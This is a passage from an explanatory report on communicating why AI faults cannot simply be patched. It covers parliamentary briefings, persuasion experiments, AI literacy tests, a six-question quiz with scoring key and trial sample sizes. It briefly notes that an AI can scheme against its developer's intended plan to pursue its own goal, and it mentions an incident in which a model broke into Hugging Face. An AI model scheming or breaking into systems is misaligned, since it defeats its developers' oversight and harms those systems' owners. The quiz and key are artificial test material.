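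That follow-up is a leading question, and people may agree with it to be polite. A more informative question would be what the board would need to know and who would tell it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, staff at OpenAI had seen warning signs and let the tests continue, so a good board could still have acted too late.

Other people give up on managing AI. García Martínez has heard parliamentarians ask how anyone could manage something so powerful when nobody has managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. The reply was that a technology is hard to withdraw after its release, so the time to act is before it is released. This is a fair answer for models whose weights have been published, but it concedes too much for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can still restrict, retrain or take down the chatbot.

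Listeners may also assume that an AI must be conscious or evil before it can scheme against its developers. García Martínez prefers to address this in one sentence before anyone raises it. A system without feelings can still work out that the plan its developer intended is not the best way to reach its own goal.

### What a manager has to decide

A manager has to decide which tasks to give an AI system and which of its answers a person should check. The worked explanation about refunds covered one such decision. For others, a rough calculation helps. Suppose a check costs *c*, a mistake that gets through costs *h*, and the model makes a mistake with probability *p*. If the check catches every mistake, it pays for itself when

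p × h > c, or p > c / h

If a check takes £2 of staff time and a wrong answer about delivery dates costs the company £10 in goodwill, checking pays only if the model is wrong more than one time in five. If the mistake is a wrongly approved refund of £2,000, checking pays whenever the model is wrong more than one time in 1,000. By the rule of three, the supplier would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a single failure to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

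Even those tests wouldn't be enough, because customers have a reason to look for wording that gets them a refund. A manager doesn't need to know what a weight is to work through the two examples and see why the assistant may answer delivery questions on its own but shouldn't approve refunds.

### What a legislator has to decide

Legislators have to decide how much to demand of developers before a model's release and how much to leave to correction afterwards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does some of both. It makes large developers publish their frameworks for managing serious risks, protects employees who report dangers, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It doesn't require state approval before a release.

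A legislator who thinks AI can be patched may find this almost enough, because they expect incidents to be reported and then fixed. One who understands how developers correct models will ask how the state will know that a correction worked on cases unlike the one reported, and whether the model should keep its access to other people's systems while engineers retrain it. If the developer has published the weights, they will also ask how a correction helps someone attacked with an old copy.

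In a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, 87% of people in Britain supported making AI developers prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. García Martínez supports this demand by comparing AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before the public uses them. The comparison with bridges is weak in one respect, because an engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear, while a developer whose model passes every test has only put an upper limit on how often it fails. No developer could currently comply with a law that demanded proof of safety for every possible prompt.

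Medicines are a better comparison. Regulators approve a drug based on trials, which can miss rare side effects, so they keep monitoring the drug after approval and can withdraw it. A legislator could ask for the same approach to AI: tests that the developer didn't train for, limits on use that depend on the results, and monitoring afterwards. Published weights still couldn't be withdrawn, which is a reason to set a higher standard for releasing them.

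García Martínez has also learned that legislators need to be able to explain the point to constituents and colleagues in their own words, so an argument they can't repeat is of little use to them, however convincing they found it. They need something to do as well. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Since then, García Martínez has mentioned possible next steps earlier in meetings.

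### Whom a general audience should believe

Most people will never approve a chatbot or vote on a bill, but they will hear a company announce that it has fixed its AI, a critic say that nobody can fix it, and a friend repeat one claim or the other. Kane observes that experts can quickly tell a useful insight from a generic summary, while novices don't know how. A general audience therefore needs a way to judge claims about fixing AI more than it needs further facts about training.

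Three questions are enough to assess most announcements of a fix. Did the company change the model's instructions, add a filter or retrain the model? Did it test the change on situations unlike the one that went wrong? How often does the fault still occur? A company that answers "we retrained it, and the fault now appears in about 1% of a new set of tests" deserves more trust than one that says the problem has been resolved. The same questions also help with alarming claims. Someone who insists that AI can't be fixed should be able to say whether they mean that nobody can make the fault rarer or that nobody can prove it is gone.

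People also judge the speaker. García Martínez distinguishes competence from confidence, and thinks people show competence by saying when a subject is outside their expertise and how certain they are. A communicator can do this too, for example by saying "I don't know how often this happens", which shows the audience what to look for in others.

### What ControlAI's briefings achieved

ControlAI has published the most detailed account of conversations like these. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI when the campaign began, and mostly used chatbots for small tasks such as help with a speech. Few had staff with time to study the subject.

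Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. The campaign's statement had more than 125 supporters by late July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Staffers and MPs who saw it beforehand had said nobody would sign a text that mentioned extinction. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, describes an amendment co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, which proposed binding legal powers aimed at catastrophic AI risk. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the assessment appeared.

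This is impressive for a group that started without contacts in Parliament, but it only shows support. García Martínez goes too far in treating a public stance as a sign that a parliamentarian understands the issue. The campaign's history suggests other reasons for signing. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had joined, the rest came more easily, because supporters introduced their colleagues, constituents wrote in, and MPs saw people they trusted taking part. Someone who signs because a trusted colleague did may be making a reasonable choice without being able to explain why a developer can't guarantee a correction.

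García Martínez also warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so their compliments mean little. Staffers are more candid about what they don't understand, which makes them a better audience for a new explanation.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Experiments with chatbots give better evidence of how much a conversation can change someone's opinion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

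Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a standardised scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a smaller but still large gap. The gap may be partly due to people encountering less of the covert argument, since an economic policy probably doesn't come up often when someone wants help with a recipe or a letter.

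The result gives communicators a reason to raise the subject openly rather than slip remarks about AI into other conversations. But the researchers assigned people to the persuasive conversation, and they point out that a chatbot can't force its users into one. A friend can change the subject too, so an explanation's effect depends heavily on whether people agree to hear it.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate or a political position. About half of the change in opinion remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States. The chatbots' most common tactic was to be polite and provide evidence, and chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. The facts didn't have to be true to persuade people, however. Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing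 for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones.

A listener can therefore be persuaded without being taught, either by a false claim or because the speaker had more to say than they could answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans such as debate champions, mainly because it supplied more information faster. Someone explaining why AI failures cannot simply be patched should probably stop after one point and find out whether the listener can use it. None of these experiments tested whether people could apply what they had heard to a new case.

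### Talks, articles and short lessons

The same gap appears in research on talks and reading. At the Harvard event about extinction, Kestin and Soares asked the audience for their estimates and how confident they were in them. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise, 0.80, among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Confidence rose even though Kestin spent part of a 35-minute conversation putting objections to Soares. The newcomers may have had good reasons to feel surer after an hour of argument, but the survey did not test whether they could explain any of it. More than half of the 89 people gave the same estimate before and after.

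In a study by Hou and colleagues, articles about AI's dangers lowered readers' confidence in safety testing but had no clear effect on their worry about humans losing control. Readers who lose trust in tests don't necessarily draw the writer's larger conclusion.

*Effective AI Outreach* reports a small pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These changes are self-reported, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Three minutes may be enough to worry people, but it's less likely to be enough to teach them what a developer can and can't correct.

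The evidence is stronger for lessons in which people do something. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an activity called LLMimic, in which participants play the part of a language model going through training. Afterwards, the 141 participants rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. The difference is a little over half a standard deviation, which is large for a short activity. Both groups came to trust AI less by similar amounts, so the loss of trust can't be attributed to the role-play. The researchers think it may have happened because both activities discussed AI's limitations. The effect on literacy is also less certain than the scores alone would indicate, because people rated themselves, and the Rutgers survey suggests that self-ratings are unreliable.

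Pope and Tedre avoided that problem by reading students' explanations of why language models go wrong. A teacher who repeats their homework exercise could add one question about what students expect a model to do after its developer retrains it.

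## Testing whether people have understood

After reading an explanation of why AI failures can't simply be patched, people may be able to repeat it or use it to judge a new case. They may also worry more about AI or support stricter rules. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but only the ability to judge a new case shows that someone has understood how correcting a model differs from patching a program.

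| Outcome | A question that measures it | How someone could give the hoped-for answer without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | According to the text, why can't a developer guarantee a correction? | By repeating a sentence from the text |
| Application | A company says it has fixed its chatbot's dangerous answer. What does that establish? | Only by a lucky guess |
| Concern | How worried are you about AI? | By worrying about their job |
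| Policy support | Should the government test AI models before their release? | By distrusting the companies |

### Repeating an explanation and using it

Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, taught a short course on AI to US Navy trainees who were learning to operate robots. Their general knowledge test included questions such as which of four statements about generative AI was false. They also wrote a scenario-based test. In one scenario, engineers' reports are used to check a model that predicts landing gear failures, but many of the reports contain only "mechanical issue" or "general maintenance". Trainees had to work out that the model might not learn well from inconsistent labels.

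Scores on the general test didn't rise after the course, and they didn't broadly predict performance on practical tasks in a competition. Scores on the scenario test were closely related to performance on some of those tasks. Only 13 trainees took that version of the course, so the result is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test people with scenarios.

Concern and policy support are worth measuring if a campaigner wants to change them, but they depend on more than understanding. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and sought information about it knew more about European rules, but this knowledge didn't lead directly to support for legal requirements. Support depended largely on whether people thought the existing rules went far enough. Two people who understand the limits of retraining equally well can therefore disagree about new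 laws.

### Why confidence is a poor measure

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it. Participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or of procedures, such as cooking pasta.

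One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to connect a phone to it rather than how short-range radio works. People who use a chatbot every day could easily make the same mistake about AI.

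Explanations can add to the illusion of understanding. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, summarised in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who had received explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Similarly, in the video experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings of what language models can think or feel than people who had watched no video (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7). The videos portrayed AI very differently, so the extra confidence can't have come from everyone learning the same truth.

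Researchers have also compared people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI with their test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three such comparisons, covering 2,765 people, and found a correlation of 0.055, which means that self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. But *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found only weak correlations, between 0.07 and 0.24, among 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored lower on the test, while another 59 rated themselves low and scored near the average. When the researchers analysed teachers with and without earlier AI training separately, they found a group that overrated itself only among those with training.

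Self-ratings can also miss real progress. A workshop described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but it barely changed their self-ratings, which didn't predict how well they did. *Train Yourself as an LLM* measured behaviour as well as self-ratings when it tested LLMimic, the role-playing lesson. People who had done the role-play had 42% lower odds of giving in when a chatbot tried to persuade them to pay money or choose a particular hotel. That result is more useful than a self-rating, but it doesn't show that people knew what retraining does, because someone can resist a sales pitch without knowing that.

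### Why enthusiasm and fear are poor measures

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who scored higher on multiple-choice tests about AI were usually less keen to use it. Among 234 undergraduates, each extra correct answer on a 25-question test went with a drop of 0.05 points, on a five-point scale, in willingness to use AI for written assignments. Of 301 people the researchers asked online, 64% predicted that those who know more about AI would be keener to use it, and only 17% predicted the opposite.

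In a study of 1,000 people, low scorers were slightly more interested in using AI than high scorers, even though they thought it less capable and were more afraid of its impact on humanity. Tully and colleagues explain this by the fact that low scorers were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it. For tasks that people don't associate with distinctly human qualities, high scorers were more interested.

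These are correlations, so they don't show what teaching the low scorers would do. When Chen and colleagues taught people using a mechanical explanation, those people felt more positive about language models. A communicator therefore can't tell from a rise or fall in enthusiasm whether an explanation has worked. Fear isn't a sign of understanding either, since the people in Tully's study who knew least were the most afraid.

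### Six questions and a scoring key

Verí reviewed 24 studies and found tests of general knowledge about AI, of how people check its answers and of how much they rely on it, but no validated test of everything a person needs to supervise an AI that acts on its own. Testing whether people understand corrections needs separate questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that technical questions may only measure whether teachers have seen the jargon before, so the questions below avoid words such as "weights" and "tokens". They are meant for people who have read the earlier explanation about refunds, and they cover cases it doesn't mention. The wrong options are based on real mistakes, such as expecting a chatbot to learn from a correction as a person would.

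1. A pharmacy's chatbot told a customer that two medicines were safe to take together, when the combination is dangerous. The company that makes the model retrains it and announces that it has fixed the problem. What does this tell you, and what does it leave open?

A response earns one point for saying that the chatbot will probably give this answer less often, and another for saying that it might still give it, for example if a customer words the question differently. "The company may be lying" earns no points, because a company could also lie about an ordinary patch.

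2. The pharmacy's app charged some customers twice. A programmer found the faulty line of code, corrected it and tested the app. Should the company be more confident that this fault has gone than that the chatbot's has, less confident or equally confident?

   *Score:* one point for "more confident". Someone who answers "equally" may trust every repair, or may have learned to trust none.

3. Which result would tell you most about whether the retraining worked? (a) The chatbot answers the original question safely 1,000 times in a row. (b) It gives safe answers about many other medicines, in conversations unlike those used to retrain it. (c) It says it has learned from its mistake. (d) Engineers find no errors in its code.

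   *Score:* one point for (b). People who choose (a) have missed that a model can do well on familiar questions and fail on others.

4. Suppose the company had left the model alone and added a separate program that blocks any answer naming both medicines. What would have changed? (a) The model would no longer tend to give the dangerous answer. (b) The model would be the same, but customers would see the answer less often. (c) Nothing.

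   *Score:* one point for (b).

5. True or false? Developers can make a particular kind of bad answer rarer. The chatbot's answer shows that it wanted to harm the customer. If nobody can guarantee what a model will do, there is no point in checking its answers or limiting its powers.

   *Score:* one point for true, false, false. Count each wrong answer separately as well.

6. A hospital uses a model to draft letters to patients, and a nurse checks each letter. After the model gets a dose wrong, the supplier retrains it and says the fault is fixed. Should the hospital drop the checks? Give your reason.

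A respondent gets two points for saying that the mistake could come back in a letter unlike those the supplier tested, one point for another sensible reason, such as the danger of a wrong dose, and none for saying that the checks are unnecessary because the fault has gone.

The maximum is eight points. In question 6, the scorer should mark the reason and ignore the decision. A person who would keep AI out of hospitals can still earn both points, because that decision is an opinion about policy.

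Question 5 checks for overcorrection. A reader may conclude that developers can never improve a model, that the model has a will of its own, or that nobody can do anything about its faults. That reader would still correctly answer a question that asked only whether a fix is guaranteed. Readers can also pick up beliefs that a text never states. Chen and colleagues' companion video raised people's ratings of AI's mental capacities, even excluding the five it mentioned. A test of an explanation should therefore ask about intentions even if the explanation doesn't mention them.

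For a trial, it helps to reduce the results to a single pass or fail. Under a strict rule, people pass if they earn both points on question 1 and make no mistake on question 5. People who pass know that the correction helped but may not have been complete, and that this is no reason to despair.

### A trial with a control group

To test whether the explanation about refunds works, researchers could randomly assign people to read either the explanation or a text of the same length that doesn't cover corrections, such as a short history of AI. If the control group read nothing, as in the FrameWorks surveys, the trial would only show that the explanation is better than no text. Everyone would then answer the six questions, followed by separate questions about recall, concern and policy. Two people would score the written answers without knowing which text each person had read. The researchers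 would decide in advance that the main result is the share of people who pass, so that they couldn't pick whichever measure turned out best.

Testers shouldn't also ask the questions before the reading. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (Rani, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested videos that corrected false beliefs about health on 434 women in suburban India. The more effective video moved viewers 30% of the way to completely rejecting the false beliefs they had been asked about beforehand, but only 16% of the way for beliefs they hadn't been asked about. Viewers may have learned from the earlier questions what to listen for. Two large, randomly assigned groups should start out with about the same knowledge, so such questions are unnecessary.

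### How many people to recruit

The number of people needed depends on how big an improvement the researchers want to be able to detect. If a share p₁ of the control group passes and a share p₂ of the people who read the explanation, the number needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the explanation has no effect. z₂ is 0.84, which gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of the stated size if it is real.

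Suppose the researchers expect 28% of the control group to pass, and want to detect a rise to 38%. (The 28% is borrowed from the share of Americans who chose word prediction in the Searchlight survey, and a small pilot should replace it.) Then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.10²

n = 7.84 × 0.4372 / 0.01 ≈ 343

The trial needs about 343 people in each group, or 686 in all. Detecting a smaller improvement takes much larger groups. For a rise from 28% to 33%, the formula gives about 1,326 people per group.

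If the researchers also want to test people a month later and expect to lose 30% of them, they have to start with

343 / (1 − 0.30) = 490

in each group. A common mistake is to add 30% to 343, which gives 446 and leaves only about 312 after the losses. The planners of a trial of text-message reminders, described in *Treatment Adherence among HIV and TB Patients*, made this mistake. They needed 63 people per group, expected to lose 30% and recruited 82, which would have left about 57.

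Whether 30% is a sensible guess depends on who the participants are and how they are paid. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, expected to lose 25% of participants in an online study, but recruited 125 people per group instead of 100 in case more dropped out. *Effectiveness of an interactive web-based health program for adults* assumed that online trials generally lose 50%. At that rate, the trial of the refund explanation would need to start with 686 people per group.

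Even after a successful trial with 343 people per group and an observed rise of ten percentage points, the real improvement could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 17 points. And 62% of the people who had read the explanation would still have failed.

### How a trial can mislead

Questions that echo the text can make people seem to understand more than they do. In the FrameWorks pilot, people read that AI identifies patterns in large amounts of data, then rated the statement "AI is designed to search for patterns in data." Readers can agree with that by matching the words. Similarly, the refund explanation includes the phrase "may ask in a way that nobody tested", so someone could earn the second point on question 1 by remembering it. Question 6 is harder to answer from memory because it has no customer and nobody asks anything. If many people do well on question 1 and badly on question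 6, they probably remember the explanation but can't use it.

The participants may also differ from the people the explanation is for. About 65% of Corbett and Tangen's participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had a 98% approval rate from earlier studies on the same recruitment site. Such people are used to reading instructions carefully. Researchers can give graduates less weight in the results, but they can't correct for this habit. An explanation written for managers should be tested on managers, even if that means a smaller trial.

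If two texts differ in several ways, a trial comparing them can't show which difference mattered. LLMimic's designers compared an interactive role-play about training with a video about the history of AI, so either the activity or the subject could have produced their results. Engagious changed several parts of its script at once. Rani and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same script in both videos and changing only the presenter's appearance. A communicator who wants to know whether the dog on the sofa helps should test the refund explanation with and without it, keeping every other sentence the same.

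An improvement may also fade. Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 people who held a false belief about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. Some discussed the belief with an AI tutor, some read a textbook passage that refuted it, and the rest chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The tutor reduced belief more than the passage did, both immediately and ten days later. After two months, the tutor and textbook groups no longer differed, though both still held the false belief less strongly than the third group. If the trial had stopped after ten days, it would have wrongly suggested that the tutor's advantage lasts.

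A single follow-up after a month could miss a later decline too, so a second one is worth running if the budget allows. Each follow-up should use new cases, because people may remember the pharmacy and the answer they gave. The researchers should also check who has dropped out. If the people who understood the explanation least were bored by it and didn't come back, the share who pass could rise over the month even though nobody had learned more.
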